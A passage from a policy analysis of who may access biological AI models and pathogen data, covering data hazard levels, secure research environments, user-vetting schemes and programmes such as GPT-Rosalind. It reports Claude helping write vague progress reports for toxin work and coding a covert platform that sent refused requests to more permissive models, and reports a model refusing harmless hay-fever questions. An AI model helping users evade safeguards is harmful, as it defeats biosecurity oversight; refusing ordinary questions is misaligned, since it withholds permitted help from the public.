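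Bloomfield and colleagues treat functional data more strictly because they think cells and organisms are too complicated for a model to work out a virus's behavior from its sequence alone. They say this assumption needs testing, and they point out that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without functional data. The data withheld from ESM3-open and Evo 2 were sequences, which the scheme puts at BDL-1, so those exclusions don't directly support putting functional data two or three levels higher.

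The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, a test that different people will apply differently, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They recognise the problem and want later rules, written by a new independent board, to name the virus families, types of data and quantities that belong at each level. At present, though, the US federal approach to the biological risks of AI models is "at best a patchwork", according to the Belfer Center.

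In the Sorrel case, the scheme would probably place measurements of how well human antibodies recognise variants of a respiratory virus at BDL-3 or BDL-4, depending on the virus and the variants. The laboratory would have had to classify the data before taking any blood, and a committee would have reviewed the classification, so someone would have considered the danger years before the student had any weights to post.

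### Secure research environments

For BDL-3 and BDL-4, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments, where researchers can run code on data without the data leaving the environment. A researcher first gets project approval and signs a data use agreement. They then submit their code, which runs on isolated machines that accept no incoming internet connections. A person checks each result before it leaves, and the researcher receives only approved outputs.

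Health researchers already work this way. OpenSAFELY in England lets them analyse electronic health records without taking copies, and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States keeps its records in a similar enclave. For pathogen data, the checkers would have to look for dangerous biological content as well as private information. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside the environment, because the model could retain much of what made the data sensitive.

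The health examples show that approved outside researchers can do useful work on data they never hold. Training a large biological model under the same conditions would take far more computing power, and the examples don't show that this can be done. Bloomfield and colleagues expect such environments to be expensive, and want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Some of the other safeguards they list are further from being ready. One is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from the people who run the machines, but they concede that hiding data durably during research may be very difficult or impossible.

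### Outbreaks and appeals

Such controls would be most harmful during an epidemic, when laboratories around the world need the same data at once. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift them for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. In the *Science* version, expert panels could grant the exception.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, tests this against the events of early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, groups in several countries were studying how the virus binds to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until March. A panel would have had to grant the exception before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and it might not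 have met by then.

The delay would have affected some data more than others. A bare genome would probably fall at BDL-1, where the controls are light. The binding studies would have faced stricter controls, and even a few weeks' wait for them could have done harm. An exception that took effect automatically, for example when a health agency reported sustained spread between people, would avoid the wait. But it would also release data on a virus newly known to spread that way, and nobody could take the data back when the outbreak ended.

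The right of appeal also comes from experience with the NIH's long-standing committees that decide who may see human genetic data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, these committees can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or intended to block disfavoured research. Appealing is difficult or impossible. Under the data levels, researchers would have a guaranteed deadline for each decision on classification or access, and could appeal an adverse decision to a neutral arbiter. These protections matter more for data than they might for a grant application, because a classification could prevent a laboratory from publishing work it has already done.

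### The argument for managed access

The argument for managed access, whether to a model or to data, needs three premises:

1. People who are refused access cannot get the same capability elsewhere.
2. They cannot easily replace the part that the developer withholds.
3. The developer keeps control after letting the first users in.

Turning away a would-be attacker lowers the chance of harm if all of these conditions hold. Otherwise, the restriction mostly inconveniences honest users.

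Many tools have close substitutes. Most tools in the top category of the Global Risk Index were already fully open, so restricting a similar tool may achieve very little. At the National Academies workshop, Anthony Gitter suggested that older, non-AI methods based on how evolution has conserved a sequence can perform comparably on certain tasks, such as predicting the traits of viruses. A model is most likely to offer a capability unavailable elsewhere if it was trained on measurements nobody else has, and even then the advantage may last only until another group makes similar measurements.

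If every developer leaves its tool unrestricted because something similar is already public, the next tool will be public too. This is a good reason for funders or governments to set rules for many developers at once, but not for one small laboratory to restrict a tool that resembles five others.

Some withheld parts are harder to replace than others. There is a strong case that functional data on human viruses are hard to replace, since producing them takes laboratories, expertise and money. According to the National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, biological tools will probably also continue to depend on large datasets. The case is weak for viral sequences that are already in public databases. Weights are hard to replace if training is expensive, which is true of the largest models but not of the typical academic tool. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), an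 October study by AISI and SecureBio, found that withholding code does not by itself secure control, although the evidence was less clear for the most complex tool tested.

Lasting control is the most demanding of the three. A host keeps control as long as it pays for the servers and resists pressure to release more, which was about six months for AlphaFold 3. When a developer sends weights to approved users, control depends on every user's honesty and computer security. The NTI rule would give anyone with a suitable project the full version of a level 4 tool, so each approval would create another place from which a copy could leak. Carter and Butchello suggest keeping such weights on protected machines that prevent downloading, which in practice means hosting them. Secure research environments give the strongest control because the data never leave.

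Temporary control still has some value. A two-year delay could give vaccine developers, or the companies that screen DNA orders, time to prepare. But Kembery and colleagues are right that one bad release anywhere can create a worldwide risk that lasts indefinitely, so a restriction that is likely to fail soon shouldn't count for much in deciding whether to build a dangerous model.

All three premises are most likely to hold for new functional data on dangerous human viruses kept in a secure research environment, and for models trained there that other scientists use through a host. They mostly fail for a small model trained on public sequences. They could have held fairly well for Sorrel, which used ordinary public sequence data but new blood measurements. If the laboratory had published the code but withheld the measurements and the weights, an outsider would have had to run their own study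 to rebuild the model.

### Reproducibility and peer review

The open-science objection to hosted access is that it limits how well outsiders can check a result. To check one, another group has to run the same model on the same inputs, compare the outputs, and then try inputs that the developers never considered. Hosted access allows this until the operator replaces that version of the model or closes the service, after which nobody outside can repeat the published work. Even while the service runs, outsiders who get a wrong answer can't inspect the model to find out why.

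Carter and Butchello write that access to the full code, data and weights is often important for reproducibility, peer review and further development. They ask developers to treat these as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible.

Peer review is the easier of the two to accommodate. A journal has a handful of reviewers, knows who they are and already expects them to keep manuscripts confidential, so a developer could let them examine everything on a protected server. Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, set a partial precedent by creating tiered access to the data and tools behind a *Science* study that tested DNA-order screening. However, most journals still require open data and tools, and several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold.

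Even with full access to a model, reviewers could check whether it works as described, but not whether the reason for restricting it is sound. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop that nobody can make the suspect proteins in a laboratory to see whether they would be dangerous. Héctor García Martin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that government facilities could run risky experiments under strict controls. That would provide better evidence, but it would mean doing the work that worries people.

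Reproducibility is harder to preserve, because part of its value is that a sceptic unknown to the developers, perhaps a rival, can test a claim without their permission. Secure research environments preserve some of this value. Some keep a public log of every analysis run on the real data, so outsiders can see what researchers tried as well as what they chose to publish. A sceptic would still have to apply for access and wait, so deadlines and appeals matter even to scientists with no interest in biosecurity.

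Openness also helps academic careers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, reports that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software. Most still would not regard a managed-access release as a meaningful contribution, and the laboratory would have to pay to host the model long after the grant had ended. Sorrel's makers therefore had strong professional reasons to post the weights. Universities and funders could change these incentives, but a rule that expects doctoral students to act against their own careers will not be widely followed.

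Restricting access can also hold back safety research. Kembery and colleagues note that safety researchers need extensive access to the systems they study. They also found little evidence on what good or harm different kinds of access let people do, and recommended that evaluators test the same model under several forms of access. Without such tests, neither supporters nor opponents of a restriction can say how much it improves security or hinders science.

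The disagreement is narrower than it can sound. Even Gitter, who wants openness by default, said some research may be too harmful to do at all. Bloomfield and colleagues, who want controls, would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. They also argue that tight control of a few datasets would make it safer to release models openly, because anyone trying to restore a missing capability would lack the data. Open-science advocates have reason to take this proposal seriously, since restricting a small amount of new virology data could allow many more models to be published with their weights.

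## Who counts as a legitimate user

Above risk level 1, almost every entry in the NTI access rule depends on the word "legitimate". A gatekeeper applying the rule might check an applicant's identity, affiliation (institution or group), purpose (the project they want the tool for) and intent (what they mean to do with the results).

Identity is the easiest to check, with a government document and a video call. Affiliation takes a little more work, since an institutional email address shows only that someone has an account. A gatekeeper can check purpose against a grant award or by asking a colleague, and can later compare the user's stated project with their actual use of the tool. Intent isn't documented, and someone planning harm could describe the same vaccine project as an honest applicant would, perhaps more carefully.

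In practice, a legitimate user is someone whose identity, affiliation and purpose have been verified, and whose later use fits that purpose. This definition could still include someone dangerous or exclude a harmless amateur who fails the affiliation check. But gatekeepers can apply it without knowing what applicants are thinking.

### The NTI checks

Carter and Butchello suggest checks that build up with the risk level of the tool.

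| Risk level | Checks on someone who wants the full model | What the new checks establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – |
| 2 | Automated check of an email address or phone number; a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools | Affiliation |
| 3 | As for level 2, plus a call or government ID; publications, conference attendance or an employer with a relevant mission; a training module on misuse, if one exists | Identity and scientific standing |
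| 4 | As for level 3, plus project plans, supported by funding documents, evidence of institutional oversight or a colleague who knows the project | Purpose |

Many of these are alternatives, so an applicant with no publications can still pass level 3. A reasonable explanation can also replace some of the usual evidence.

Carter and Butchello modelled the checks on those used by companies that make DNA to order. Level 2 is similar to what these companies ask of customers ordering harmless DNA, while levels 3 and 4 draw on how they handle orders for DNA that resembles a pathogen or toxin. For such orders, the companies often also ask for signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. Carter and Butchello ask for less because a software tool supplies no physical material. They accept that a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

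A few interviewees thought that the light checks at level 2, besides confirming affiliation, could make it harder for general-purpose models and other bots to reach a tool if combined with hosted access. But a laboratory with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even a registration system, and levels 3 and 4 need someone with the time and knowledge to judge applications. None of the checks addresses intent directly, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the outcome depends on the good-faith judgement of whoever decides.

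### "Know your customer" for biology

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would move much of the work of vetting users to the applicant's institution. They argue that no current system can reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, because comparing it with known pathogens will miss a threat that resembles none of them. They therefore propose checking whether the user can be trusted, as banks do with customers under "know your customer" rules against money laundering.

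The scheme has three tiers. In the first, researchers apply through their home institution, which confirms who they are, vouches for the project and takes responsibility for the vetting. The model's host decides which institutions to trust, perhaps because they have a biosafety committee or a good record, and applies stricter standards for riskier models. The host also turns away anyone on government sanctions lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. An institution can sponsor an outsider, such as an independent researcher, but its standing suffers if that person misuses the model.

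The second tier screens the model's outputs for similarity to known pathogens or hazardous functions. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a researcher working on influenza vaccines triggers an alert by generating sequences that resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would see that this fits the declared project and let the work continue. The same sequences from someone who claimed to study mitochondria would lead to a closer investigation. The third tier checks for such mismatches over weeks or months, and a person must review the evidence before the host suspends anyone.

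The second and third tiers are the most useful addition to the NTI checks, because they check whether users' behaviour matches their stated purpose once they have access. They also require hosted access. The first tier is less convincing. Universities know their staff better than a model developer does, but they also want their researchers to have the best tools, and they face no consequences for vouching too generously unless someone discovers misuse.

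Because malicious users are rare, monitoring is harder than the comparison with banks suggests. Suppose 10 of 100,000 users mean harm, and monitoring flags nine of them along with 1% of the honest users. Reviewers would have to investigate about 1,009 people, of whom about 1,000 had done nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result, so human review is essential.

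Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of people and institutions whose access they have revoked, so that a banned user can't move to another platform. This would make bans much more effective, but one company's mistake could then shut a scientist out of every participating platform. Such a list would need an appeals process at least as good as the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for data.

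### OpenAI's programme for GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States, and was working with Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives three criteria for access. An organisation must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have governance and controls that guard against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment.

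OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, specified what good governance required of applicants: a way to report misconduct, controls on misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety. The person who submitted the form then had to pass a government ID check and provide basic business information. Most of these requirements concern the organisation. OpenAI checks that a company is real and well run, and the company decides which of its scientists have an approved need for the model.

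OpenAI later added a route for biodefence, which it describes in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. It pays for access for developers working on defences such as early detection of outbreaks, and qualified applicants anywhere in the world can apply. It also extended access to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development. Applicants for sponsorship describe their team, plans, budget and security controls, and OpenAI gives priority to those with a clear plan to share their results. OpenAI says in *Rosalind Biodefense Program* that it cannot give detailed feedback on proposals it doesn't approve, so although applicants may revise and resubmit, an honest applicant could be rejected without learning which part of the application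 was at fault.

On 11 September 2026, OpenAI ended the research preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, though they still have to apply. By November the company had split access into two tiers, described in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and requires a further review, but comes with lighter monitoring and, for a limited set of organisations, the newer GPT-6 version. Monitoring the more thoroughly vetted customers less closely makes more sense if the main danger is an impostor than if it is a trusted insider.

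Laboratories at US universities have their own route, the Rosalind Academic Plan. The principal investigator or a designated lab lead applies, and approval does not cover the rest of the university. The plan does not include use through the API. University laboratories outside the United States need a business agreement or a biodefence project instead.

A separate scheme covers OpenAI's ordinary models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They must report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours and cover the cost of certain third-party claims if someone uses the access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion and without a refund, which raises the question of who should make that decision. Agreeing to these conditions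 might be the hardest part of the application for a laboratory of five people without the lawyers and security department that a large drug company has.

OpenAI also favors established scientists in a general scheme unrelated to biosecurity. Applicants must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Students can join by invitation but cannot apply (University of Oklahoma, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*).

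### Anthropic and Google

Google DeepMind has a simpler rule for AlphaFold 3 and releases the weights only to noncommercial users. This protects Google's commercial interests but is a poor test for biosecurity, because it would exclude a careful start-up and could admit a university laboratory that worked for a weapons programme.

Anthropic has relied heavily on two other controls. It does not offer its models in certain countries, and it uses classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers whoever the user is. In 2025 it was already exempting some users from the classifiers' restrictions. Based on five cases it made public in September 2026, the company now argues that advanced biological capabilities need trusted-access programmes as well as filters.

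### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of investigations into many kinds of misuse. The five biology cases involved working scientists. Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries.

| Research | What Claude did | How the filters responded |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, planned at a military institute | Helped edit later research documents | Blocked the application |
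| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Collection of animal venom toxins, with a system for designing new ones, mainly for painkillers and other medicines | Helped build both | Left it largely unimpeded |
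| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague | Left it largely unimpeded |

Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that the scientists intended harm. All five projects could have produced useful medical knowledge. The orthopoxvirus proposal, for instance, aimed to confirm that removing a viral gene makes the virus less dangerous, but someone could use the same finding to identify which gene to preserve. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the users for accessing Claude from unsupported regions, which it could do without determining why they wanted access.

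The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, makes the finding sound worse than it was by describing the 35 as having "potentially concerning activity".

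Two former US officials who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication were alarmed. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

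Anthropic was more cautious. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the cases are evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls to do dual-use research, not evidence of imminent biological threats helped by Claude. In *Anthropic report* (2026), Céline Gounder, a physician who writes about public health, emphasised that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that there were no legal guardrails to protect against such use.

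Anthropic's wording fits the published facts better than Weber's. The strongest sign of bad faith seems to be that the scientists hid, using anonymous email addresses, resellers and servers in the United States, but a scientist in an unsupported country has to hide to use Claude even to study crop diseases. The vague progress reports are harder to explain innocently, though a secretive defensive programme might also want them. Military involvement justifies a closer look, but armies also develop vaccines to protect their troops.

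A user's own intent is sometimes not enough to judge whether their access is legitimate. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. One of those researchers applying for a tool today could answer every question honestly without revealing the harmful intent, which belonged to superiors whom no gatekeeper would have interviewed.

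These scientists might therefore have passed the NTI checks. At least some had institutional posts and real projects, and a state laboratory can easily supply funding documents and a colleague to confirm the plans. The checks work better against someone who has to invent a laboratory. To stop a state programme, a gatekeeper would have to refuse particular institutions or whole countries, as Weber recommends for Russia, China and North Korea. That would also exclude the ordinary civilian science that made up most of the 35 efforts.

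Such bans are also hard to enforce. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models, but the operator was back within days. The platform then used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude had written most of the code for this after the developer described the task as reducing excessive refusals. Verifying users does little if they can get the same answers from another company without verification.

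Anthropic concludes that trusted programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. The toxin cases partly support this, since a filter that has only a technical request to assess cannot tell a painkiller project from a weapons project. A trusted programme can't detect intent either, but it provides a named user, an institution to contact and a record of use, so anyone who wants to stay hidden cannot use the model. Anthropic also wants to retain some data to detect misuse, whereas the chikungunya platform had hidden its users' content by using a service that retained none.

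### Three applicants for one model

Most applicants are not working on weapons, and they care about how long the checks take and whether they can pass. Suppose Sorrel's laboratory had kept the weights private, rated the model at level 4 and adopted the NTI checks, and three honest applicants now ask for the full model.

The first is a doctoral student at another university who wants to test whether Sorrel is as accurate as its makers claim. The student has a university email address and a passport, so identity and affiliation take minutes to verify. A conference presentation makes up for the lack of publications. But the project has no grant of its own, so the easiest way to document it is through the student's supervisor. A helpful supervisor could do this in an afternoon, but if the supervisor hopes to collaborate with Sorrel's makers, they might prefer not to help a student look for the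 makers' mistakes, and the application would probably go no further.

The second is a start-up with four employees developing antibody treatments. Its founders published papers as postdoctoral researchers, which gets them through level 3. The company's website is two months old and deliberately vague because it hasn't filed its patents yet. Its funding document is a confidential agreement with an investor, and the colleague who confirms the project is a co-founder. This is normal for a young company, but a front company could supply the same evidence. Sorrel's makers will either accept weak proof or spend weeks asking for more.

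The third is a public health laboratory in a low-income country that wants to know whether its vaccine stocks will work against a new variant. Its purpose has the clearest public benefit of the three. Staff use free webmail because the ministry's server keeps failing, so an automated check rejects the application before anyone reads it. The director writes again and reaches the student who built Sorrel and now handles applications between experiments. They speak by video call. The laboratory has few publications in its own name because foreign partners led the papers, and it has no grant award because the ministry funds it from its general budget. A letter from the director settles the matter six weeks after the first email.

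The NTI scheme doesn't formally exclude any of them, since it allows alternative evidence and reasonable explanations at several points. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. Their interviewees suggested flexible criteria, human review instead of purely automated checks, and free or low-cost access for all legitimate users. All three would have helped the public laboratory, but they cost money, and Sorrel's makers have no budget for screening applicants.

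If Sorrel were available through a host, all three applicants would face the lighter checks for level 3 and would not have to document a specific project. This would help the student and the start-up most. The public laboratory would still fail the automated email check, but it would no longer need to run the model itself, which it might not have been able to do.

The other schemes would rank the applicants differently. Under the proposal from Feldman and colleagues, the student's university would vouch for the project, so access would be easy if the host trusted that university. The start-up and the public laboratory might need an established institution to sponsor them. A sponsor risks its reputation on someone else's project, so it may refuse or expect a share of the credit. To use GPT-Rosalind, the student would need the head of a US laboratory to apply, or an institution with its own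 agreement. The start-up would need formal controls on insiders, which are ill-suited to four people who share an office. The public laboratory could try the biodefence route, which is free and open worldwide, but it would have to convince OpenAI that its security was adequate.

### Privacy and refusals

To pass the checks, scientists who are already afraid of being identified would have to give a developer their names, their plans and perhaps a record of everything they ask. A virologist might reasonably want a trusted-access programme to verify their identity without storing their unpublished ideas. OpenAI does not automatically give approved users of GPT-Rosalind its zero-retention option, and Anthropic's experience suggests why a developer would hesitate. Investigators need records of past use to recognise a pattern, but honest users are exposed if those records leak or a government demands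 them.

People who don't apply or don't pass are left with models whose filters may refuse legitimate questions. For example, AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would not answer questions about what causes hay fever, how asthma medicine works or how antibiotic resistance develops, although it did explain what DNA is. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 typically answered the refused questions accurately. Anthropic confirmed that the broad filters were deliberate and said they reflected the model's greater ability to help with highly risky biological research.

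This anecdote covers only a handful of questions, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses working biologists or whether the filters stop anyone dangerous. But refusing to explain hay fever has no obvious security benefit when an older model from the same company will explain it. A professor with a trusted-access account may never notice such refusals, but a schoolteacher or nurse, who has no research project to put on an application, has no comparable way around them.

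## Who has the authority to grant or refuse access

Because Anthropic runs the servers, it can stop a schoolteacher from getting an answer about hay fever. This is a power to refuse, meaning the practical or legal means to stop someone from using a model. A body has a right to refuse, not just the power, when the people it turns away have good reason to accept its decision, even if they think it got their own case wrong.

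The person who can control access to a model is often not the one best qualified to judge applicants. The student who built Sorrel could have withheld its weights from everyone, despite having no training in judging strangers and no duty to explain a refusal. A national board of experts might judge applicants well but be unable to recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Six tests of authority

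| Test | What the body has to show |
|---|---|
| Expertise | It can judge both the model and the applicant |
| Independence | It doesn't gain or lose money by its answer |
| Public rules | Applicants can read the criteria before they apply |
| Reasons | A refused applicant learns which criterion they failed |
| Appeal | Someone who didn't make the decision can reverse it |
| Reach | The decision still has effect in other countries |

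People already expect most of these from a licensing office or a court. Reach is different because it concerns power. It still belongs on the list because any refusal may make an honest scientist lose time or work, and refusing adds little safety if an attacker can get the same model from another country.

Decisions about access require expertise beyond biology. Edward You represented the FBI when US officials drafted their 2010 guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the group had to address both what people were ordering and with what intent, but did much less about intent. Its members knew biology, public health, policy, national security and the DNA industry. In hindsight, he would have added people who understand logistics and how vendors deal with their customers. By that standard, a committee made up only of virologists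 would lack much of the expertise it needs.

No existing body passes all six tests, and some of the tests conflict. An impostor can use a full explanation of a refusal to learn what to fake next time, and the people who know a model best usually work for the company that sells it. Some failures are easier to repair than others. If the reasons for a refusal must stay secret, a reviewer with a security clearance can still hear an appeal, but an applicant who gets neither reasons nor an appeal has no protection against a mistake.

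### Developers

A host can suspend an account within minutes, change a filter the same day and see how people are using the model. A government would have to ask the host to close an account. Developers also tend to learn of a danger first. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

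This is a strong argument for letting developers carry out decisions and act in an emergency before anyone else has looked at the case, but a much weaker one for letting them write the rules. A drug company with a large contract brings in money, while a public laboratory in a poor country may cost more to check than it will ever pay. This difference can affect whom even an honest developer admits. OpenAI publishes its criteria for GPT-Rosalind but gives no detailed feedback to those it rejects for its biodefence programme.

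Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the United States will continue to rely on AI developers to regulate themselves after six large companies signed a joint commitment in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies added deadlines in December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor and form a team that monitors model safety. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

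The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could still make a company's decisions more independent, depending on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see. But the commitments with deadlines all concern safety controls. None offers reasons or an appeal to a scientist who is refused access, so even a company that kept every promise would fail those two tests.

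University laboratories are developers too. They have less commercial interest than OpenAI, though they do have rivals. Almost none could staff an appeals process, so Sorrel's student would have to investigate each case, decide it and hear any appeal.

### Funders and CEPI's platform

A funder can set access conditions before anything dangerous exists. Yassif points out that researchers have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need. Whoever pays for those data can decide in the grant agreement who will see them. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons, similarly told Axios that large projects should produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access so that legitimate scientists get the datasets most open to misuse (Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

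CEPI, the vaccine coalition, is now designing a platform on these lines. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe an AI system that would combine data and tools for every stage from tracking pathogens to designing a vaccine and submitting it to regulators. AI agents would plan and coordinate many of the steps. CEPI wants health officials, vaccine manufacturers and others around the world to use the platform, and would verify users more strictly for requests with higher dual-use risk. CEPI is working with RAND to identify how someone might misuse the system.

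CEPI doesn't sell access for profit, and it intends to set clear, objective criteria for every level in advance. That would put it ahead of most developers on independence and public rules. In March 2026, CEPI held a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa. Participants wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context, which is harder to write down than objective criteria, and to be made under representative and transparent governance.

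Objective criteria and attention to context can conflict. A rule requiring an institutional email address is objective, but it would exclude a public health laboratory whose ministry can't keep its server running. A reviewer who considers context would admit that laboratory, but might also admit an old colleague without proper scrutiny. CEPI could publish the criteria, accept several kinds of evidence for each, and make reviewers explain in writing whenever they depart from the criteria. This takes staff, which a funder can pay for more easily than a laboratory can.

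The same access system will also protect patients' data, licensed data and companies' proprietary designs. Using one system is efficient, but refused users could be unable to tell whether CEPI was worried about a pandemic or a partner's patent. CEPI depends on partners for tools and data, so it isn't wholly free of commercial pressure. It should therefore give the reason for each refusal. Carter and Olsen describe no appeal procedure, though technical work has only just begun and CEPI is still developing the platform's governance.

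A platform's operator can control access only to its own system. CEPI can refuse someone access to its system anywhere in the world, but it can't stop them from downloading a similar tool funded by someone else.

### Journals and the Microsoft arrangement

Journals have influence because scientists need to publish. The US Government policy of July 2026 suggests that editors consider stricter review than usual for manuscripts on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The suggestion doesn't mention AI models.

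The best precedent for AI is the tiered release of data from an October 2025 paper in *Science* by Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Microsoft scientists and their collaborators had found that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past some of the software that screens DNA orders, and they worked with screening providers on a fix before publishing. Anyone who wants the sensitive material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material.

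The arrangement's main merit is that the people who want credit for the paper don't decide who may check it. A rival who suspected a mistake would apply to IBBIS rather than to Microsoft. The journal still judged whether the science was sound, but accepted that not every reader would see everything. For a single dataset with a willing custodian, this arrangement meets the tests of expertise and independence better than a developer's own scheme would.

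This arrangement will be hard to repeat thousands of times, because somebody has to pay the custodian and find the reviewers. It also depended on authors who wanted the restriction. Authors who don't want one could try another journal or, like Sorrel's makers, release the weights before any editor sees a manuscript. A journal can back a restriction that authors have already accepted, but it can rarely impose one.

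### What American law requires

Governments have two advantages that no other candidate for this authority has. They can compel unwilling developers to comply, and their intelligence services may know that a respectable institute is working for a weapons programme when its own junior scientists don't. Some company leaders want binding rules in at least one area. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were among the signatories of a 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA orders, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

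So far, though, the main US rules on dangerous biology control funding for experiments, not access to models. The White House executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (5 May 2025) moved to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 dual-use policy, but the replacement took until July 2026.

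Most purely computational work falls outside both the order and the July policy. The order defines the dangerous research as research on an infectious agent or toxin, and does not mention AI or software. The 2024 policy offered only voluntary guidance on computer models. A university would therefore not need approval under any of the three to post a model like Sorrel.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) identified another gap: federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, apart from work with certain listed agents and toxins. The May 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for such research and to propose legislation where they lacked authority. More than eight months after that deadline, the July policy still left the matter to a working group and acknowledged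 that stopping all such research would take a new statute. The policy does require institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding to report potentially dangerous work funded by others.

Where the policy does apply, it creates a body that looks much more like a rightful authority than any company programme. A single independent panel is to review potentially dangerous projects before an agency funds them. The government must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and their expertise must include molecular biology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The panel should finish each review within 90 days where practicable, or 30 for urgent cases, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous.

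The policy provides no appeal, and the panel only advises the funding agency. The panel would still pass most of the six tests if it worked as planned. But it reviews proposed experiments, and nobody has given a comparable panel the job of deciding who may use a dangerous model.

Its beginnings also show the harm that waiting for a government can do. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, told researchers that projects the agency had flagged under its May and June 2025 notices would stay paused until the panel and the detailed guidance existed. Some had already been waiting for about a year. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious-disease experts said the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. A similar pause on access to vaccine-design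 models would probably do more harm, because so many more people use them.

### The European Union, Britain and China

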